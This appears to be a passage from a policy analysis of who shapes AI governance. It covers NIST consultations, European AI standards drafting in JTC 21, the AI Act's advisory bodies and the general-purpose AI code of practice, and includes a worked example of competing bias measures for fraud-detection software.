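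Reva Schwartz, who led this work at NIST, said when the guide came out that many threats to public trust lie beyond the technology itself, and that comments from a wide range of people and organisations had emphasised this point. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because agencies seldom credit commenters with a specific idea. NIST then carried the idea into its main framework, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature".

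Civil rights groups succeeded here with a factual claim. They knew how discrimination happens in housing, hiring and policing, and this knowledge helps engineers find errors that a test on data would miss. NIST could adopt it without taking any power away from the organisations that use AI. Six months later, the ACLU asked for affected communities to become decision-makers, which was a claim about who should be in charge, and the ACLU got much less.

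### Changing values by instruction

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in a new national plan for AI. It received more than 10,000 comments and published them that April. Journalists who read them found that many individuals objected to AI companies' use of copyrighted work, much as in the British consultation that closed a few weeks earlier. The resulting AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, has no recommendation on copyright, so counting the comments would be a poor way to predict what the plan contained.

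More than 25 of the plan's more than 90 recommended actions name NIST, according to slides for the agency's advisory committee (NIST, 2026). One is for NIST to remove any mention of climate change, misinformation, or diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The administration said this would protect free speech and keep social agendas out of AI.

The White House's instruction is a value input, a claim about which harms and aims a risk framework should cover. Christiano holds that citizens and their representatives should choose the aims, so on his view the White House, which is elected, was entitled to give the instruction, while the ACLU is not elected. Still, NIST treated the two very differently. The ACLU had to support its value judgments with a rationale and 60 footnotes, while the White House needed only one sentence.

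The instruction also affects a passage in the framework's governance section that the ACLU had praised, which recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about AI risks. The ACLU wanted NIST to add affected communities to that recommendation, but NIST may now have to remove the diversity language instead. However, the instruction does not mention fairness or bias, which the law under which NIST wrote the framework requires it to define. Removing the word "misinformation" also won't make chatbots less likely to give voters the wrong polling date.

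NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. More than a year after the plan, it still described its revision of the framework as in progress. The 2023 text remains the current version, although NIST published a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026. NIST has not said whether it will consult the public on the deletions. If it does, commenters could argue about the replacement wording, but probably not about whether to make the deletions.

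A later order has changed NIST's vocabulary much faster. On 29 September 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies have followed it unevenly. NIST's drafts from November, however, already refer to "SI systems". People who want to comment on guidance for ordinary scoring software may now have to search for a term that most people associate with machines far more intelligent than humans.

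### Writing the first draft for standards bodies

Since 2025 NIST has been testing a different way to involve outsiders in standards through its "zero drafts" pilot. Outsiders usually see a standard only after a committee has written it. In the pilot, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and then submits it to a standards organisation. NIST says it aims to speed up the work and broaden participation. By March 2026 it had published two outlines, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models, but no full draft of either.

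The pilot makes it easier to take part at the start, because nobody has to join a committee and an outline is short and simple to change. In September 2025 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, submitted its *Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard on AI* (2025). It asked NIST to include civil rights impact assessments in the testing process, along with mandatory tests for unequal effects by race, gender, disability and age.

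These requests suit a standard better than they would have suited the framework. A standard can set strict requirements even if it is voluntary, and two laboratories could run a test for unequal effects in the same way. The timing was less favourable, because the coalition wrote seven weeks after the White House told NIST to remove diversity and equity from its main framework.

The saving may also be temporary, because once NIST hands over a draft, the standards organisation's committee can rewrite it under its own rules. A coalition that won a clause on bias testing would then need someone on the committee to defend it, possibly for years, against experts whose employers pay for their time. If NIST published a reason for each important clause and the committee had to explain any deletion, a group without a seat could at least see what was removed and why.

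### The 2026 consultations on AI agents

In 2026 NIST requested information on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by using a person's email and files. The request drew about 400 submissions, over four times as many as either draft of the framework. NIST asked about new threats, ways to measure security, the limits of existing cybersecurity methods, and how to restrict and monitor what an agent can access. An engineer can answer all of these questions. A person whose bank details an agent leaked could describe what happened, but NIST did not ask how much risk other people should bear to save an agent's owner time.

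On 9 November NIST published a draft guide to attacks on AI systems, including agents, with comments due by 18 December. The guide is intended for people responsible for designing, developing, deploying, evaluating and governing these systems (NIST, 2026). That audience makes sense for a catalogue of attacks, because people affected by the systems have little to add to the definition of a hacking technique, and requiring technical expertise excludes few legitimate claims there. Two weeks later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft, on measuring how much AI improves what people can do, with comments due by 22 February.

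NIST has also made it easier to listen to and join its discussions. More than 1,700 people registered for a March 2026 webinar on AI standards. A May workshop on managing AI incidents drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Participants discussed harms from malfunctions as well as cyberattacks, but the follow-up work NIST listed mostly concerns cybersecurity guidelines and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. It does not include a way for people harmed by a system to report an incident.

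Free webinars and email comments make it easier to send feedback to NIST. They help less with knowing what to send, which is probably harder for most people. NIST could help by asking in plain terms for people's experiences, and in one case it has come close. In spring 2026 it planned online roundtables with the White House science office on AI in healthcare, finance and education, to gather examples of both successful and unsuccessful adoption. A patients' group could describe a failed hospital tool without citing a clause or a paper. But the stated purpose was to lower barriers to adoption, so NIST's staff might well record the patients' complaint as a barrier. It is unclear where they would record a request that the hospital stop using the tool.

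## How European AI standards are drafted and who can change the text

A European standard could address the claimant's complaint that nobody looked at her file by requiring the software to withhold any recommendation to stop payments until a caseworker has recorded a review. Somebody would first have to propose that clause to JTC 21, the committee that drafts AI standards for CEN and CENELEC. It would then have to get through several rounds of comments, at least one vote by national standards bodies and a review by the European Commission. Different people hold the rights to draft and to vote, so a group that can speak freely at one step may have no say at the next.

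| Step | Who can propose or comment | Who decides | Main cost to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | Annex III organisations, which the Commission consults | The Commission | Knowing that a request is coming |
| Working-group drafting | Experts appointed by national bodies, and Annex III organisations | The group, by consensus | Membership fees, travel and a lot of time |
| Committee draft | Much the same people | The working group | Defending each comment in meetings |
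| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country | National standards bodies, by vote | Finding and understanding the draft |
| Formal vote, which CEN and CENELEC may now skip | National bodies and Annex III organisations | National standards bodies | A seat on a national committee |
| Review and citation | Commission officials | The Commission | No public stage exists |
| Objection after citation | The European Parliament or a member state | The Commission | Persuading a government or the Parliament |

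The four Annex III organisations are the EU-funded bodies that represent consumers (ANEC), workers (ETUC), the environment (ECOS) and small firms (SBS). They are named after the annex to the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation that sets the criteria for them.

### What the Commission asks for

The standardisation request determines the subjects on which standards can give a presumption of conformity. The European Commission issued the first version in May 2023 and an amended one in 2025, covering the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. It also required CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they had helped small firms and societal groups take part effectively.

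Some JTC 21 members want a technical report on assessing effects on fundamental rights, a subject close to Article 27 of the Act but outside the Commission's request. In September 2025 ETUC wrote in its newsletter that such projects would give way to the requested ones. At the end of that month the Technical Board, which oversees the whole CEN-CENELEC programme, postponed registering any new AI project outside the request until the public enquiry on the requested standards was over. This order of work is sensible when a law depends on the standards, but it also means that Commission officials had ranked the subjects before any claimant could comment on a draft.

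### Getting a clause into the draft

JTC 21 has five working groups, and the one on foundational and societal aspects drafts the text on human oversight. According to ETUC, that group was still expecting contributions in September 2025, "including from civil society organisations". A claimants' union could have offered its clause then, if it had an expert who could attend.

Most experts join through a national standards body, which charges a membership fee, and they usually pay for their own travel. In its investigation *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory, which later complained to the Ombudsman, quotes an expert from a non-profit who waited nine months for access to the documents. In the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), 8 of the 14 member states that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal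 groups or academics who wanted to take part in national standardisation.

In a working group, experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their country. The group works by consensus, so nobody can simply outvote a lone expert from a non-profit. But drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies with an internal policy can offer it as the starting text. A vendor whose software already records which caseworker opened a file could paste in its own manual, while the claimants' union would have to write its clause from scratch and then persuade vendors to change their products.

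Many European standards begin as international ones. According to the committee's own progress chart from autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards in preparation were highly similar to texts from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. The Annex III organisations have no automatic right to take part in the work of those bodies. This mattered for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard whose definition of risk the Commission later rejected. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody challenged that definition at the international level until people saw it in the context of European law. JTC 21 then spent more than a year deciding whether to build on the text, and agreed to go through it line by line.

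CEN and CENELEC still wanted to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard, without legal effect under the AI Act. ETUC recorded 21 approvals for that proposal, 5 abstentions and no votes against.

Keeping a clause in the text takes even more work than proposing it. When JTC 21 circulated committee drafts in 2025, the risk management draft received more than 1,300 comments and the quality management draft more than 1,100. At five minutes each, a working group would need about 108 hours, or 54 two-hour meetings, to discuss 1,300 comments, and an expert who missed the relevant meeting could not defend hers. By December the group was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions.

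JTC 21 also removed material to save time. The risk management standard was to include a catalogue of risks as an annex, but JTC 21 turned it into a separate document. ETUC reported that the group had set earlier contributions aside to finish the main standard faster. The group planned to return to the catalogue in 2026. Engineers can manage without the catalogue because the main standard tells them how to look for risks. For someone like the claimant, though, it is probably the easiest place to contribute, because she could write an entry such as "loses her income for five months after a wrongful flag" herself.

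### The public enquiry and the votes

Anyone from a country whose standards body belongs to CEN or CENELEC can comment at the public enquiry without joining that body. National comment periods differ, and ETUC warned that some close before the overall deadline. As of December 2025, JTC 21 planned to open the enquiry on the draft covering human oversight on 23 January 2026. The claimant would have needed to know that her complaint belonged under "AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1", a title that doesn't mention benefits, fraud or caseworkers.

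National standards bodies vote on the draft at the enquiry stage, the working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies then normally hold a second, formal vote. In October 2025 the Technical Board allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the formal vote on AI standards if the enquiry vote was positive. It also asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive the results for information and final comments. According to ETUC, some experts objected, and the committee's chair wrote an implementation plan that took account of their concerns.

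Both measures are a reasonable response to delay, which also hurts the claimant because the rules on high-risk systems are on hold until the standards are ready. But they take opportunities to influence the text from the people who have the fewest. Without a formal vote, the Annex III organisations can no longer comment on the revised text before publication or give voters their opinion of it. A small group of already active experts also excludes newcomers.

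The Commission's influence has grown. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the implementation of the AI Act. They cannot vote, and the Commission says they do not draft the standards. But a standard that fails the Commission's review brings no presumption of conformity, so the committee has a strong reason to follow their advice. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fit together. Later that year the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft, and the drafting team began what ETUC called a comprehensive redrafting.

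From late 2025 the Commission also planned to assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. This should prevent wasted work, but it may also make drafters reluctant to accept large changes from the public, since each one could create problems in a text the Commission has already checked. A claimants' union with only an hour available might do better to write to the AI Office before the enquiry than to fill in the comment template during it.

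### What Annex III organisations can and cannot do

*Annex III Organizations* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's slides from a January 2026 briefing for the people who run its committees, lists the rights of the four organisations. They can join any technical committee as observers and any working group as experts, without restriction. They see the working documents and can comment at the enquiry and during the formal vote.

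At either ballot, an Annex III organisation can also file a favourable or unfavourable opinion on the draft, a right that no other expert has. All voters can see the opinion while the ballot is open, and CEN and CENELEC present it with the results. It does not count as a vote and cannot change the outcome. CEN and CENELEC told the committee officers that they expect the organisations to use opinions constructively, and on standards they have worked on.

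ETUC, which gave part of the same presentation, described the right of opinion as nice to have but with "limited teeth", and said it hardly uses it. The national bodies hold the votes, and to influence them all ETUC would need 34 experts, one for each member of CEN and CENELEC, which it does not have. If each expert spent ten days a year on the national AI committee, that would take 340 working days, or about one and a half full-time jobs. The ETUC secretariat has 3.6 full-time posts for standards on everything from firefighting equipment to hairdressers' gloves. ETUC's member unions could join the national committees themselves, but the confederation said it was hard to motivate people to do so.

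ETUC called the system "pay to play". Companies benefit from taking part because they have to comply with the standards to sell their products. Unions and rights groups get no such return and need outside funding for as long as the work lasts, often several years. ETUC therefore joins a committee only if the standard directly affects workers and the confederation has an expert available and can afford to stay.

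Some of ETUC's objections would not fit a comment template. ETUC holds that certain subjects belong in negotiations between employers and unions, and cites international standards projects on staff allocation and performance management as examples. A union can improve the wording of such a standard clause by clause, but doing so helps complete a document that it thinks a standards committee should not be writing.

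EU money pays for most of this participation. The European Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and SBS €1.65 million. These sums, like ETUC's €366,000, cover all fields of standardisation. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. SBS, a small-business organisation, leads the working group that wrote the quality management standard and is writing the risk management standard. It has therefore had more formal responsibility for these texts than any single large company. ECOS mostly monitors the work.

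None of the four represents the claimant. The categories suit products that people buy or use at work, and she neither bought the fraud software nor works with it. ANEC might take up her case as a consumer issue, and ETUC might do so on behalf of the caseworkers. Other non-profits have joined JTC 21, including Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, and 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, but they do not have the Annex III right to file an opinion. The AI Act uses product law to regulate how public agencies treat people, but the system of representation is still designed for products. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, two academics cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, say the Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards as proof of compliance with fundamental rights.

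### Two counts of who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. Their code of conduct asks participants not to reveal who else took part or where the others work, and Commission officials see only which national body appointed each expert. Two attempts to count the members produced results that seem to contradict each other.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's own survey |
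|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2024 | Spring 2025 |
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other public pages for people who described themselves, or whom others described, as involved | A questionnaire to committee members and experts |
| People counted | 143, when the Commission put the total at more than 200 | Not public |
| Result | 55% from companies and consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia or "independents" |
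| Full results | Summary and method are public | On a platform that requires a login |

The survey's organisers, a task group on inclusiveness that ETUC chairs, asked respondents about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. They planned to compare the answers with attendance at plenary meetings to track changes, according to ETUC (2025). They also asked about experience in standardisation, time spent on it, and knowledge of the AI Act and fundamental rights. JTC 21 circulated the results internally in August 2025. The newsletter was due to publish a summary in its next issue, but that issue contained none, and the December issue listed the survey's topics but no figures. The only public result is one sentence in the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman.

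Consultants may explain much of the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory found 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies, a combined 55 percent of the sample. If those 24 consultants had ticked "independent" on a questionnaire, companies would make up 38 percent (54 of 143) and everyone else 62 percent. Both statements could then be true of the same people. It is unknown whether any consultants ticked that box, or what share of members answered.

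The two samples could also differ for ordinary reasons. People who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may be more likely to have something to sell, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume such a bias. People who answer a questionnaire from a task group on inclusiveness may be more likely to care about it. Membership may also have changed between the two counts. The Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory during its investigation that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and a year later it told the Ombudsman that the other groups made up the majority.

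Even an exact count would not be a good measure of influence. The "more than half" figure combines four groups with different aims, and civil society's share alone could be quite small. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people actually followed the work and at most five wrote the text. A record of who proposed each clause and who paid for their time would be more useful than either headcount.

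### The national committees

The national bodies decide how to vote after consulting committees of their own members, and civil society is less represented on these committees than on JTC 21. On the British committee, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 2 people from civil society among 89 members. On the French committee, the share was about 4 percent. On the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and branches of the electronics company Philips outnumbered civil society organisations.

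A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One long-standing expert, speaking anonymously, described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer federation BEUC, said she had seen an expert defend a comment that came from another country but from the expert's own company. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, and Microsoft hosted the committee's February 2024 plenary in its Dublin office.

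Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous interviews, so its account of motives deserves some caution. Its basic point about resources is harder to dispute, because the committee's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, also made it. Delegates have to present the position their national committee agreed, so a delegation leader cannot simply follow an employer's wishes. That safeguard depends on how balanced the national committee is. With 2 of 89 seats, civil society members would need a lot of help from academics and officials to change a position.

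### Bias as a choice of measure

JTC 21 is also drafting a standard on managing bias, and its scope contains a value choice that looks like a technical definition. ETUC reported in December 2025 that it would cover how to assess and treat bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", measured against their own specifications for the system. The provider is the company that builds the software, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, in this case the benefits agency.

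This wording has a technical reason. A fraud model is useless unless it treats some claims differently from others, so a tester needs a document listing which differences the designers intended. The specification is the obvious choice, but the people whom the software scores do not write it.

Suppose single parents and other claimants each file 10,000 claims, and investigators record twice as much fraud among the single parents.

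| | Single parents | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Recorded as fraudulent | 200 | 100 |
| Frauds that the software catches | 180 | 90 |
| Honest people it flags | 1,620 | 810 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 10% | 10% |
| Share of honest people it flags | 16.5% | 8.2% |

The vendor and the claimants' union can disagree about whether the software is biased without either making an arithmetic mistake. The vendor can call it unbiased because it catches 90 percent of the frauds in both groups and its flags are equally reliable in both, while the union can object that an honest single parent is twice as likely to be flagged as other honest claimants.

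Better engineering can reduce the gap but cannot make every measure equal. Let *f* be the share of claims that are fraudulent, *d* the share of frauds that the software catches, and *r* the share of flags that are correct. The share of honest people whom the software flags is then

*d* × (1 − *r*)/*r* × *f*/(1 − *f*).

If *d* and *r* are the same for two groups but *f* is not, this result must differ between them, unless every flag is correct. The vendor could flag fewer honest single parents by raising the cut-off for that group, but it would then miss more fraud among them than among other claimants. (The recorded *f* may itself be wrong, for instance if investigators have examined single parents more often.)

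Someone therefore has to decide which inequality matters most. The drafters could require equal treatment of honest people or equally reliable flags, or they could tell vendors to choose a measure and document it. The last option looks neutral and is the easiest to agree on, but it leaves the decision to the vendor and the agency. If neither minds that honest single parents face twice the risk of being flagged, a definition limited to unwanted bias would not cover that disparity.

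The scope leaves some room. It states that the document "includes" this kind of bias, which does not rule out others, and it places the definition in the context of the AI Act, whose purpose is to protect the people affected. Drafters could therefore require vendors to report the share of honest people flagged in each group, whatever the specification says. ANEC has tried to help experts see such choices with a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights, which it presented at a public webinar in October 2025.

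The standard may still govern procedures more than results. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Shrishak similarly said that a company could follow every prescribed step for detecting and addressing bias and the harm could remain.

### Should the drafting be public?

Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint to the European Ombudsman relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) opened finished standards to the public. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over building material in Ireland, the Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law and pointed to the Commission's duty to monitor closely the work of the standards bodies. The group asked for the experts' affiliations, the minutes, the names of consultants' clients, and rules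 on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission said that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, companies that build AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose technical expertise it needs. The Commission added that standardisation is a private activity, and that it may check the result against the law but may not interfere with the technical content. It also pointed to the grants for the four Annex III organisations and to the survey.

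The Commission is probably right that excluding AI companies would produce worse standards. Engineers who have built a logging system know which records it can keep and what they cost, and in November 2025 Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. But this argument applies to only part of the complaint, because requiring experts to say who pays them would exclude nobody. The Commission objected to disclosure by citing the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards, and said the effect on their business model would need assessing. That is a reasonable ground for not giving away drafts, but a much weaker one for withholding a list of employers, which is no substitute for a standard.

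The Commission's division between law and technical content is also less clear than it sounds. When opening the inquiry in September 2025, the European Ombudsman noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect safety and fundamental rights, as well as technical ones. Choosing a measure of bias is one such choice. If the Commission cannot interfere with it and the public cannot see who made it, people who disagree can only object through the comment template.

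In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting with Commission officials. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On her reading, a court might still have to answer a question that the Commission treated as settled.

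The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She credited the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and with working to increase civil society participation, but suggested ways to make procedures more open. Two days later, her office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a news item that gave her suggestions more prominence than her finding.

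The Ombudsman's decision is good evidence that the Commission has done what the law now requires, but weaker evidence that the drafting is balanced, because she supervises EU institutions and has no power over CEN, CENELEC or the national bodies. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission either, and the Commission can only encourage the standards bodies to be more open unless a law gives it stronger powers.

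### The first standard and the proposed regulation

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the first to complete the whole process. The working group unanimously agreed on the draft in October 2025, and the public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which gave it legal effect from 14 October. The comment period is over, but the European Parliament or a member state can still formally object that the standard fails to meet the Act's requirements. The Commission would then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

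CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as part of a broader suite of standards still in development. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives drafters time to settle questions such as how to measure bias. Rights groups can use that time only if they can afford to stay involved, and those that rely on annual grants may find another year of meetings harder to manage than a short deadline.

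The Commission has also proposed a new regulation to replace the one from 2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), a commentary for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source software and open standards, lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements among the proposal's main elements. The proposal would create a chief standardisation officer and a centre of excellence, and change how people get access to standards. It also deals with designating standards bodies and with common specifications, which let the Commission have rules written without a harmonised standard. Adach expects open source organisations and communities to benefit significantly. Many of them already have members who write technical specifications for a living, which societal groups usually lack.

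The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text. For societal groups, much depends on whether the new requirements apply to the national committees. If they apply only to the European bodies, ANEC and ETUC might gain better access to working groups they can already join, but national committees like the British one would keep the votes. A duty to publish experts' employers and consultants' clients would not burden civil society, and it would let a claimants' union see whether support for a clause came from seven countries or from one company.

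## EU codes of practice and advisory bodies that select by expertise

Companies that build AI can send employees to JTC 21, which publishes no list of its members. The AI Act also creates two advisory bodies. The Act sets the criteria for choosing their members, and the Commission publishes the members' names. Both bodies require their members to have expertise, including the one meant to represent people with a stake in the rules.

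### Who can join the Forum and the Panel

The Advisory Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The forum's membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, but the Commission has to choose members "from amongst stakeholders with recognised expertise in the field of AI" (European Commission, *Article 67*).

Legislators did not define "recognised", so the Commission decides whether, for example, a welfare rights adviser's experience counts. CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025) reports that the call for members invited organisations with a proven track record in AI-related fields and that the work is unpaid. A claimants' union might qualify by describing its casework on fraud flags, but it would then have to spare someone for two years.

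The Scientific Panel has a higher formal threshold. Its members must have scientific or technical expertise and be independent of every AI provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*. The European Commission widened the expertise requirement in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which also accepts sociotechnical expertise and mentions knowledge of fundamental rights and equality, "as appropriate".

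The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) left that mention out of its general criteria but listed rights assessments and discrimination among the subjects in which candidates could qualify. Candidates also needed a PhD or equivalent experience and "proven scientific impact". A scholar of discrimination law could meet these conditions. The conditions seem reasonable for a body that has to judge, for example, whether a benchmark measures a dangerous capability.

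| | Advisory Forum | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 174, plus five permanent members | 60 |
| Qualification | "Recognised expertise" in AI | PhD or equivalent experience, and scientific impact |
| People who work for AI providers | Can be members | Cannot be members |
| Non-commercial members | 36 from registered non-profits | No quota, since members serve as individuals |
| Subject | The whole Act | Mainly general-purpose models |
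| Advice nobody asked for | Only in its annual report | Can alert the AI Office to a risk |
| Company documents | No special access | Can ask the AI Office to obtain them |
| Pay | None | For tasks that the AI Office requests |

The biggest difference between the Panel and the Forum is in their powers. If 31 of the Panel's 60 members agree, they can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. The Office must process it within two weeks, although it may close the alert without acting. If 20 members agree, the Panel can ask the Office to demand documents from a company. The Forum may prepare opinions only when the Commission or the Board requests them.

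An alert can start enforcement against a named company, so there is a good case for leaving alerts to independent people who can assess the evidence. The case for making the Forum wait for an invitation before it writes a non-binding opinion is weaker.

The Forum's one right on standards is that the Commission must consult it when preparing a request to the standards bodies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). This right came too late for the standards on high-risk systems, which the Commission requested three years before the Forum existed, but it would apply to any future request on general-purpose models.

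### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

For general-purpose models, a code of practice takes the place of the missing standards, as Torchio and Goodger (2025) explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*. The AI Office appointed thirteen people to write the first code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Participants could comment but not vote. The AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs for expertise, experience and independence, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Four of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now sit on the Scientific Panel, where they may have to advise on how well companies assess risks that the four helped to select.

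| Date | Step | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | Consultation | Anyone, and almost 430 responses arrived |
| 30 September 2024 | First plenary | Nearly 1,000 approved participants |
| 23 October 2024 | First provider workshop | Companies that build general-purpose models |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | Participants, who sent 354 written comments |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | Participants, until 15 January |
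| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Participants, until the end of March |
| 3 July 2025 | Final plenary | Participants, who heard about the last changes |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | Companies, which could now sign |

To join the working groups, participants had to apply by 25 August 2024 and pass an eligibility check. In *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the European Commission lists the types of participant, from model providers to civil society and academia, but does not say how many there were of each.

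In a partial count, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl reported that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, and that 15 American companies made up almost half of those on the list for the provider workshops. That list therefore had a little over 30 organisations. The other 350 or so included rights groups, publishers, small firms and universities, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

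Google complained to the European Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. This was true by headcount, but the developers had meetings with the drafters that nobody else could attend. The first was a workshop held three weeks before the first draft, and the Commission named it and the open consultation as the draft's two sources.

### The complaint about access

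Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in April 2025 that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting. Their report describes working group meetings in which participants submitted questions beforehand and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves but could apply for a speaking slot, sometimes before they had seen the document under discussion.

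Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

Rights groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19.

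In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) reported that a Commission spokesperson denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim doesn't fit the Commission's own description of the process. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission explains that it invited providers to dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation" because they were the main addressees of the code.

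That explanation is a better defence than the spokesperson's. Companies sign the code voluntarily, and only they can say whether a test is feasible on an unreleased model. This justifies holding the workshops, but not waiting until the third draft to meet rights groups. The AI Office had also promised all participants minutes of the provider workshops, but the campaigners' sources, mostly anonymous, said the minutes never arrived.

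In June 2025 the two groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who supported the drafting, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The contract had gone to the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and to CEPS, the think tank that summarised the 2024 consultation on banned practices. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Intellera belongs to Accenture, and Google, Meta and Microsoft are paying members of CEPS.

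Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be democratically problematic. According to insiders, the consultants' work included reviewing or summarising written comments. Whoever summarises comments decides which arguments a busy drafter sees, so the AI Office had good reason to require the consultants to be as independent as the Act requires the Scientific Panel to be.

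### Which risks companies must assess

The most serious dispute was over which risks developers of the most capable models would always have to assess. The main list initially included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the final version did not.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Other risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | One of six listed risks | Possible additions |
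| Second draft | On the mandatory list | On a new, optional list |
| Third draft | On the optional list | On the optional list |
| Final code | Companies decide whether it qualifies | Companies decide whether they qualify |

In the third draft, a company had to check for an optional risk only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. The second condition comes from the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to those capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Harm to fundamental rights is one way a risk can have that impact.

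On this reading, discrimination is a poor candidate for the mandatory list because even simple software, like the system that flagged the claimant, can discriminate. By contrast, if only the most capable models can give useful help with making a nerve agent, that risk is clearly specific to their capabilities. The drafters did not exclude every risk to society, since they kept harmful manipulation on the mandatory list.

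Critics replied that legislators had deliberately named fundamental rights in the definition. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they argued that the most influential providers must assess risks to rights and democracy, and that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to narrow a law that legislators had agreed.

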